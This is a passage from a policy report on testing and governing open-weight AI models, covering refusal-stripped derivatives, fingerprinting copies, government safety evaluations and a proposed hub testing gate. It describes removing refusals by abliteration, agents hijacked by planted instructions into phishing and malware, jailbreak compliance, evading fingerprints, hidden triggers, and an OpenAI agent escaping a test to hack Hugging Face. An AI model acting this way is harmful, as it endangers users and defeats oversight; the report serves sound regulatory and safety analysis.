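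Production of modified models also rose, from about 89 originals a month to about 338, after a tool that automated the work appeared in late 2025. No government could run a full weapons test on each of them. Most wouldn't need one under current law, because modifiers favour small models. Those with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41 percent of the entries. By the 6 × P × D formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth of the EU threshold.

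These figures are rough. No person checked GPT-5's sorting, and the researchers did not measure its error rate. The keyword search misses models whose uploaders describe them in neutral terms. Collecting everything from 15 prolific accounts may make the field look more concentrated than it is. The study also counts repositories, some of which may hold identical weights.

The study also did not test whether the safeguards were gone. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests, so the removal is often incomplete. Some people clearly use these models to cause harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate or recommend them, and classified a quarter of the applications, such as malware generators, as explicitly malicious.

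### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's threshold, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute normally becomes the provider of the new version. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must then notify the Commission and evaluate the new version.

To see how much training this takes, suppose that K3 uses 84 billion parameters per token (3 percent of its total) and that Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Compare the threshold with a fairly generous fine-tuning run of 1 billion tokens:

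- Threshold: 1/3 × 6 × 84 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 84 billion × 1 billion ≈ 5 × 10^20 operations

The fine-tuning run reaches one twelve-thousandth of the threshold. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $700, while reaching the threshold costs about $8 million. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the difference comes entirely from the amount of new training data. Someone modifying K3 would have to train it on 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Making a quantized copy takes little or no training.

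Someone who modifies a model but cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original uses a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. Reaching it with K3 would still take training on more than 6 trillion tokens.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It reasonably wants to spare the many developers who adapt models for ordinary purposes. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because removing all of a model's refusals can take little compute.

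The European Commission has some room to go further, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A version of K3 without refusals arguably poses a different risk. But an uploader could answer that the Commission's FAQ mentions only the compute figure and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

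Holding the original developer responsible would make more sense. The guidelines justify the duty on large-scale modifiers partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect the risk. Moonshot can easily foresee that people will remove K3's refusals, so its risk assessment should cover that.

### Tracing a copy to its original

For one test to cover many copies, a hub or regulator has to know which model each copy came from. Either can easily recognise an unaltered re-upload by its hash, since two different files almost never share one. But saving the model in another format changes the hash, so this method misses quantized copies and derivatives.

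Hugging Face also lets uploaders declare a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60 percent of models on the hub have no documented parent, according to research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models, but the cards rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had influenced a model, for example by generating its training data.

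People who modify a model often name the original voluntarily, because downloaders want to know what they are getting. 10a Labs established the original model's origin for all but 6.3 percent of the repositories it studied. But someone who wants to avoid a test can leave the original unnamed or lie about it.

Statistical fingerprints don't depend on the uploader's honesty. A derivative keeps most of its parent's weights almost unchanged, so software can compare the two models' weights directly. A tool by Bin Adil and Aamir samples weights from the same positions in each model and measures how closely the samples align. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes. A quantized copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 out of 1 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

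Another method, by Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, computes the overall size of the weights in each layer:

t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all the weights in W)

A value calculated from one table of weights in each layer forms a curve from the first layer to the last, and related models have similarly shaped curves. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, comparing these curves distinguished copies of a common base from models that merely came from the same series, and both from unrelated models.

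Measuring only the distance between two models' weights would be less reliable. According to *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), the weights of CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, are farther from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models.

The published accuracy figures are excellent but come from small tests. Bin Adil and Aamir identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in their main test, with no false matches in 107 comparisons. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used a different fingerprint and matched all 76 derivatives to the correct one of six families. Quantized copies were the clearest matches and merged models the least clear. Finding no false matches in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true false-match rate of almost 3 percent. At that rate, a hub that made thousands of comparisons a day could accuse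 many innocent uploaders.

Fingerprints are worse at showing how a model was modified than at showing which model it came from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool labelled one lightly fine-tuned model a quantized copy, and it often can't distinguish fine-tuning from quantization at 4 bits or fewer. Removing refusals can be a similarly light change. A hub could therefore learn that an upload came from K3 but would have to question the model to find out whether it still refuses.

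Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. An uploader can rearrange the weights without changing how the model behaves, which defeats the simpler fingerprints. *SELF* (2025) reports that the tested methods of erasing its fingerprint badly damaged the model, but other researchers have beaten fingerprints once considered robust. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model inherits none of the old one's weights.

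A developer can instead plant a fingerprint in a model before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports that one such fingerprint survived in all 57 tests on altered models, as well as some distillation, with no false detections in three models without it. However, Casper and colleagues warn that ordinary modifications can make many existing watermarks undetectable. A foreign developer that ignores testing rules is also unlikely to plant a fingerprint.

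Checking every upload looks feasible, at least when the original model is known. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all the relationships between models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A regulator would need far fewer, because it only has to compare each new upload with a short list of tested or dangerous models. At two minutes per upload, about nine computers could scan 6,000 uploads a day, although very large models would take longer.

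### Should uploaders have to prove who they are?

A hub could require identity documents from anyone who uploads a large model. A regulator would then have someone to question or fine, and people might be less willing to publish leaked models. But under the one-third rule, most people who upload derivatives don't have to test them, so the regulator couldn't penalize them for not testing even if it knew who they were.

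Some people have good reasons to hide their names. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis later disappeared from the group's online repository. Researchers who accuse such a powerful company may reasonably fear for their jobs. However, an identity rule for large uploads would not have affected this group, because they published an analysis rather than a model.

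Dissidents would have more to lose. A programmer in China who publishes a version of Qwen that answers forbidden political questions is also removing safeguards, and could go to prison if the authorities obtained the hub's records. The hub could keep names private and release them only under a court order, but hackers or governments might still get them.

Checking uploaders' identities only for models above a certain size, say 100 billion parameters, would protect most uploaders' anonymity. But it would miss most of the modified models that 10a Labs counted, and small models are becoming more capable. Determined uploaders could also use someone else's identity or a hub that doesn't check.

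Open-source principles are a weaker objection to checking uploaders. The European Commission accepts that a licence can still be called open source if the developer verifies the people who obtain its model, provided the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country. Checking uploaders would restrict far fewer people than checking everyone who obtains a model.

The best compromise is probably to require uploaders to identify themselves only when a hub cannot match their large model to a tested original. A dissident could then publish a version of Qwen under a pseudonym if Alibaba had tested Qwen with its refusals removed. Someone who disguised a copy of K3 to defeat the fingerprint would have to identify themselves, because the copy would look like a new model of unknown origin. The main gap would be derivatives trained on dangerous material, because they would still match their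 tested parents. Hubs could ask for a short capability test when a large derivative's weights differ noticeably from the original's, though a small amount of harmful training might not change the weights noticeably.

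## Testing the weights after they are published

A government can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. American, British and EU bodies have begun testing Chinese models this way. In 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, published results within about a month of a model's release, which is quick for a government but too late to stop anyone from copying the weights. The published results cover hacking much better than biological weapons.

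### How an outside test works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes each step of such a test. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warns that tests run on Z.ai's online service might give different results. A government that runs the model on its own servers can also keep its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the next model on them.

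Testers should cut the servers off from the internet, because a model told to hack a practice target may attack a real one. An OpenAI agent did this in July 2026, when it got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

CAISI then checked that the model was working properly by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests of science and mathematics. It used a version with 8-bit weights, apparently the one Z.ai serves to customers. Even leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered GLM-5.2's scores on other mathematics tests by 5 to 10 percent.

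The next step is to run the same tests on reference models, since a score of 32 percent on a hacking test means little by itself. Testers usually choose closed models with known release dates, so they can express the result as a lag in months. To combine many tests into one score, CAISI borrows a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the probability that the model solves the task:

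p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) estimated 800 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can. AISI allowed five attempts at each of its short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI still thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them.

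Finally, testers should choose their benchmarks before seeing the results, as CAISI did for V4 Pro. On DeepSeek's own selection of tests, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was eight months behind. On the public GPQA Diamond questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

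### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's first large evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency on 30 September 2025, reports two striking safety results:

- Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
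- With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 percent.

The hijacking result matters most to companies that use the model, because they are the victims when an agent obeys an attacker. The jailbreak result is less informative about the danger of published weights, because users can remove the model's refusals anyway.

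Readers may reasonably suspect bias, since the announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later reports are more favourable to Chinese models, which makes the reports more credible. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also tried publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked.

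CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, with skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning them into attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

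GLM-5.2's safeguards would not hinder a careful criminal much. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

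UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. GLM-5.2's score differs from the one in CAISI's own report, so small differences between separate reports mean little. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

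The institutes also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. But a one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker with many potential victims.

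### The British and European tests

AISI's July study of open models used simulated networks and 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background, and the hardest eight need at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it only got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

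AISI also estimated that a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4 Pro would usually not get as far. V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task, and AISI got around this by trying again.

The EU is at an earlier stage. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 9 October that two EU bodies were testing Chinese open-weight models. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, runs them on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing "a couple" of them. The officials who confirmed the tests gave no results, and one said safety and security were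 not the main focus of the JRC's study.

Access to closed models can take much longer. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA got the two models within days of each other, but one took months of negotiation with its developer.

ENISA and the JRC are also building a shared testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The European Commission says it will mainly help operators in critical sectors learn to use AI safely, so it may not produce the weapons and hacking tests that a mandate would require.

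### From publication to result

| Model | Weights public | Government test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Published 30 September 2025 | 125 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Carried out in November 2025 | At most 24 days to the test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About April 2026 | Published 1 May 2026 | About a month at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Report dated 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
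| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Published 23 July 2026 | 4 days before the weights |

The GLM-5.2 report may have come out later than its date suggests, because it cites a stock-market value from 17 July, 31 days after the release. Even 22 days is a long time for a popular model, given how quickly other companies began selling access to K3.

K3 was the exception because it launched online before its weights were published. The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests, citing the way K3 was hosted, and AISI planned to test it more fully once the weights were out. Even a preliminary result is valuable before the weights are published, because that is the last chance to persuade a developer to keep them private.

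When a developer announces a release in advance, governments could shorten the delay by preparing their hardware and tests beforehand. They could do little when a developer publishes without warning. An automated set of questions may take days, but the most serious tests, such as studies of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, take much longer.

### Testing without the safeguards

Users can remove an open model's refusals, so a test that leaves them in place may understate the danger. One common method is abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI acknowledges that open models are vulnerable to this and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. But it did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. For the American closed models,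 it switched off the developers' external filters and left the trained refusals in place.

This choice probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores, because the model did not refuse the exploit tasks. It could make a large difference in biology, where refusals can hide a model's capabilities. CAISI's report includes general science tests, but none that measures how much a version without refusals could help with a biological weapon. CAISI may have run such tests and kept the results secret.

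A thorough evaluation would test three versions of the model: the published one, one with the refusals removed, and one the testers had trained further on dangerous subjects. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss trained this way, and it still did worse at biology and hacking than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered.

Making a dangerous version of an open model is less of a worry than making one of a closed model, because anyone else can make one too. Testers could also download one of the many versions already online. Carelessly removing refusals can damage a model's abilities, so testers should first check that the version still performs well on ordinary tasks.

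### Can developers make safeguards permanent?

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model on harmful data, then adjusts the weights so that the next attack makes less progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced a method of this kind that withstood many of the attacks in its own tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat the method. A developer can prepare only for attacks it thinks of, and once the weights are public, attackers have unlimited time to find others.

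A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal once its refusals are gone. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

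An attacker could afford the computing needed to go beyond that amount. At the prices used earlier for K3, training on 300 million tokens would cost about $200. Finding that much useful text about biological weapons would be harder, and selecting it would take some expertise.

Filtering the training data is also less suitable for preventing hacking, because finding and exploiting software flaws uses the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Developers have to filter the data before or during training, so filtering cannot fix K3. AISI assessed in July that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk. For now, a regulator should assume that a determined user can remove an open model's safeguards unless the developer has shown otherwise.

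### What an outside tester does not know

A tester can have the weights without knowing how the developer made them. In the description of K3 that NVIDIA published with its copy, the amount of training text is listed as undisclosed, as are the methods Moonshot used to collect and label it. Regulators can only estimate K3's training compute, partly because they don't know how much text was used.

Secret training data also makes test scores harder to interpret, because a model may have been trained on the questions. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Private tests such as PortBench mostly solve this problem. They do not help much with finding a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model behave differently, because testers are unlikely to use the phrase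 by chance.

The version a government tests may also differ from the one a criminal uses. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, with standard software for running agents. Someone else may train it on more examples of attacks, and better tools can make a model more dangerous without any change to its weights. A government would therefore have to repeat its tests of the most capable open models every few months, especially after a widely used tool or derivative appears.

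### Is a late test still worth doing?

One objection to testing a model after its weights are published is that a test cannot prevent misuse once everyone has the model. Testing it then is pointless if the only purpose is to decide whether to release it.

The objection is strongest for biological weapons. A warning that a public model can help someone make a pathogen does not produce a vaccine, and it tells malicious people which model to download. A government whose tests find this should probably share the result privately with health agencies and the sites hosting the model first.

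Late tests are much more useful against hacking, because defenders can repair software in days or weeks if they know they need to hurry. Estimates of how long they have differ widely. ENISA (2026) estimated in July that open models could match the frontier in 9 to 12 months, between spring and summer 2027. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). With that lag, open models would match Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, between September and November 2026. A bank would plan very differently under the two estimates, and regular tests of open models are the best way to find out which is more accurate.

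Test results can also help hosts decide whether to keep offering the model, and help buyers who have not yet adopted it decide whether to use it. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation during procurement. A bad result for K3 would also give regulators a reason to question Moonshot before it published the next version.

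A government could also use a test done after publication to justify restrictions. In the EU, the test could help the Commission designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. In the United States, a CAISI evaluation could provide much of the evidence for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

Lawmakers could make this faster by deciding in advance which results lead to which restrictions. For example, hosts might have to suspend downloads of any model that completed a realistic network attack in more than half of its attempts. K3, which succeeded in one attempt out of ten, would have stayed online. A fixed rule would give officials less room to favour their own country's companies. But they would have to update the test as defences improved, and keep some of it secret so that developers could not train their models to fail it.

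## Hugging Face and other hosting platforms as the place of enforcement

A model hub can block a file before anyone downloads it, even if the uploader is anonymous or in another country. Hugging Face could ask for proof of testing before it publishes a very large model, though no current law requires this. This would keep untested models away from many ordinary users, but people could still download them from hubs abroad. It would also give a lot of responsibility to NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face and opposes restrictions on open models.

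### How a hub publishes, limits and removes models

Each model's repository on Hugging Face has a public page and keeps successive versions of the model's files. Visitors can download the files with a click or a line of code. They can also try some models on the page, or rent computers from Hugging Face to run them.

Uploaders can gate a model so that visitors have to log in, accept its licence and share contact details before downloading it. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, Hugging Face gave access only to people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, doubt that ordinary gates prevent much abuse, because platforms don't verify the contact details.

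The hub can also limit access itself. Gorwa and Veale describe several measures:

| Measure | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the online demo | Casual visitors can't try the model, but can still download it | Hugging Face's first proposal for GPT-4chan, 2022 |
| Delist the model | It becomes harder to find, but the link still works | An option in Hugging Face's 2023 policy |
| Require a login | Only account holders can download | GitHub, for a face-swapping program, 2018 |
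| Disable the repository | Nobody can download from it | Hugging Face's final decision on GPT-4chan |

Hubs can block users by country too. GitHub already makes its users follow American sanctions and export controls, and it got a licence to serve developers in Iran.

### Hugging Face's size and rules

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and hosts over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to NVIDIA. The company is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Terms of Service*, so American authorities can give it orders directly.

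Hugging Face's content policy of August 2023, which Gorwa and Veale reproduce, restricted content that "promotes high-risk activities", including weapons development, and code designed to break into computers. It did not require developers to test their models. A rule against promoting weapons is also a poor fit for general-purpose models such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot promotes for coding and office work regardless of what else it can do.

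Hugging Face reserves the right to act against other content if advances in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, an entry on a website that tracks platforms' terms. The company could probably use this clause to require testing without waiting for a law. But it has been slow to act on some known harms. 404 Media reported in 2025 that Hugging Face was hosting 5,000 models that imitated real people without their consent, and that its policy did not explicitly forbid them.

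Anyone who wants a model removed can click "Report the repository", choose a reason such as "legal issue" and describe the problem. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that this opens a public discussion. That is reasonable for a broken model or a disputed licence, but regulators would need a private channel for warnings about biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas, an uploader who disagrees with a removal can email a complaint to the company's legal department.

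### NVIDIA's purchase

NVIDIA announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion of this is for Hugging Face's investors, and up to about $1 billion is for employees who join NVIDIA, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. In October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The inquiry may not lead to any action, according to the Reuters story, which NDTV published as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

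NVIDIA promises that Hugging Face will support open models "from every model builder." Turning away untested models would be hard to reconcile with that promise. The chief executives of both companies also signed a letter this year urging the government to support open models and not restrict them, according to Fortune (2026). Neither company is likely to volunteer to enforce a testing mandate.

### What three hubs did with troublesome uploads

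Hugging Face had no content policy when GPT-4chan appeared on the platform in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber, had made it by training an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board, then let it post over 30,000 messages there. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo. Staff later blocked it completely, saying they could not find a licence or access restriction that would ensure people used it only for research.

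A year later the company removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. It cited the licence of the underlying software, which banned political uses. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat the model as legitimate satire. They are sceptical of hubs enforcing whatever conditions a developer writes into a licence.

GitHub's most relevant case came in 2021, when it removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, while criminals were already using those flaws. Security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and partly because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub then adopted a narrower policy aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware. A hub that hosts a model that is very capable at hacking would face the same dispute, since defenders would want to use it too.

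Civitai, an image-generator hub with fewer than ten employees, shows the weakness of relying on uploaders' honesty. In 2023 it promised human review of images made with models of real people, but only if the uploader had marked the model as depicting a real person. When it tightened its rules, one user spent an hour downloading celebrity models in case Civitai removed them. Removing a published model can prompt people to copy it, which is a good reason to do any testing check before publication.

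### Why models are harder to moderate than pictures

A moderator can usually look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate for two reasons. First, a model can contain content that appears only when someone enters the right prompt. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, for example, had memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. Second, a model is a tool that can have both harmless and harmful uses.

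A hub could judge a tool by what its developer intended, by how people have misused it, or by what it could be used for. Intention is the easiest to assess. GitHub, for example, considers how an AI project is configured and marketed. But a testing mandate is about what a model could do, and a moderator can't find that out by reading the model card or opening the files.

Gorwa and Veale conclude that hubs cannot analyse every model for every harm and will need outside help. They propose "evidence packs", standard forms that specify what a complainant must show before a hub acts. A testing mandate could require uploaders to submit similar packs before publication.

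### What the law requires of hosts now

In the EU, hubs fall under the Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to let people report illegal content. A host that learns of such content and doesn't remove it quickly can become liable for it. But the report must be precise enough for a "diligent economic operator" to recognise the problem without a detailed legal or factual investigation.

A complaint that Moonshot never tested K3 would probably fail this standard, because Hugging Face could not tell from the files what tests Moonshot ran or whether training took more than 10^25 operations. A formal Commission decision against K3, with the hashes of the files attached, would be much harder to ignore. The Digital Services Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users upload, so the EU would probably need new legislation to require checks on every upload.

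The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. With 18 million users worldwide, Hugging Face appears to be well below this threshold, although people can also download models without an account.

The AI Act adds few obligations for a hub that only stores weights, because such a hub is neither their provider nor their distributor. The Act also leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules for hosts unchanged. Gorwa and Veale, writing when the AI Act was still a proposal, noted that EU product-safety law lets authorities order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate. It is unclear whether authorities could use those powers against a model that nobody has built into a system.

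In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property. Courts have not settled whether it covers model weights. Hugging Face could argue that weights are information supplied by a user, like a video. A victim's lawyer could answer that K3 is a working product. Hugging Face's argument would be weaker if it had also run the model for the attacker, because its own service would have helped produce the harmful output.

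Congress could avoid this argument by explicitly requiring hubs to check whether models have been tested. Without that requirement, Section 230 leaves Hugging Face free to remove an untested model but gives it little reason to do so.

### The supply-chain proposal

The US government might be able to impose some duties on hubs without a new law. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, suggests using Executive Order 13873, which lets the Commerce Department restrict information technology linked to foreign adversaries. The department would treat model repositories as part of the technology supply chain and require them to document where models come from and scan the models for known signs of tampering.

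Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, worries mainly about sabotage. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. In July 2025 another firm, Pillar Security, reported that attackers could hide instructions in a common type of model file. Hugging Face declined to classify this as a security problem.

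Scanning for tampering protects people who download a model, but K3 could pass every scan and still help a criminal break into a company. Records of origin would be more useful for a testing mandate, because they would help hubs trace copies. Because the order focuses on foreign adversaries, it may not cover a leaked American model or an upload of unknown origin.

### A testing gate, step by step

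A law could require hubs to run a testing gate, a check that a large model must pass before the public can download it. It could work as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The gate applies to models with more than 100 billion parameters. Common file formats list the dimensions of each table of weights, so software can count the parameters without running the model. The hub also checks dataset repositories, where someone could hide weights, and rejects very large files that it cannot read. If a fingerprint matches the model to a tested original and the weights are nearly the same, the hub publishes it at once.
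2. **Proof.** Any other large model needs a signed certificate from an approved tester. The certificate lists the hashes of the files, the dangers tested, whether the testers removed the model's refusals, and whether the result was below a limit set by law. It leaves out details that would help someone make a weapon.
3. **Verification.** The hub's software checks the signature and compares the hashes. A public body such as CAISI or the AI Office approves the testers and repeats some of their tests. Nobody at the hub has to assess biology or hacking results.
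4. **Waiting.** The tester has 30 days, during which the model stays private. If the tester misses the deadline, the hub publishes the model anyway, provided the uploader has given their identity and cooperated.
5. **Appeals.** The hub rechecks a disputed fingerprint within three working days. An uploader who disputes a test result can ask a second approved tester to repeat it, and can then go to court. The model stays private in the meantime.

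A model card would not be adequate proof of pre-release testing. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in the cards of 75.2 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models, but those sections often contain only general warnings and don't describe any tests. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how well its developer had documented it.

The appeals process should also let uploaders stay anonymous when they are only disputing a false fingerprint match. American copyright law requires users who contest a takedown to identify themselves, which discourages some people with good cases.

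Storing models that are waiting for a test creates a security risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a thief who did the same could release the untested models. To reduce this risk, the hub could delete its copy after fingerprinting it and have the uploader send the weights directly to the tester.

### Kimi K3 and a pseudonymous upload at the gate

K3 is far above the size limit and has no tested original, so Moonshot would have needed a certificate. The British and American results of 23 July would not have been enough, because they covered only hacking and the testers used K3's online service, so they had no files to hash. If Moonshot had sent the weights to an approved tester at K3's launch on 16 July, the 30 days would have ended on 15 August, and publication would have been 19 days later than it was.

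That is a modest delay for access to the largest hub, so Moonshot might have accepted it. If it had refused, Hugging Face would have rejected K3 and NVIDIA's 4-bit copy, because the copy would have matched an untested original. But Moonshot could have published the weights on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, and the companies that sell access to K3 could have downloaded them from there.

Suppose an approved tester had examined K3 with its refusals removed, and someone uploads such a version under an invented name. The fingerprint matches, so the hub publishes it within minutes and the uploader stays anonymous. If the uploader has rearranged the weights so that the fingerprint no longer matches, the hub treats the model as new and asks for a certificate and a name, and the uploader will probably go elsewhere.

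A leaked closed model would also look new to a hub, so an anonymous uploader could not publish it there. Developers could give hubs fingerprints of their private models, so that a hub could recognise a leak and warn the developer the same day. Small models would go unchecked, including any trained on dangerous material.

### How many uploads the gate would stop

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of Hugging Face's models by size, but existing figures allow a rough estimate. The hub gained about 6,000 repositories a day in the first ten months of 2026. Models make up about two thirds of everything it hosts, so perhaps 4,000 of the new repositories are models. Those above 100 billion parameters account for 1 percent of downloads. The calculation below assumes that they also account for 1 percent of uploads, and that nine in ten of them are recognisable copies of tested originals:

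- Large models: 4,000 × 0.01 = 40 a day
- Large models without a tested original: 40 × 0.1 = 4 a day

The true share of large models could easily be several times higher or lower. Even at 5 percent, the gate would require a certificate for only about 20 of the 4,000 daily uploads.

Enforcement would be harder at first, because every large derivative of Qwen or DeepSeek would need its own certificate until testers have examined the popular originals. A regulator should therefore have the most copied models tested before platforms start requiring certificates. That may take months, since CAISI took at least three weeks to publish a report on one model.

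### Would bad actors still need an American company?

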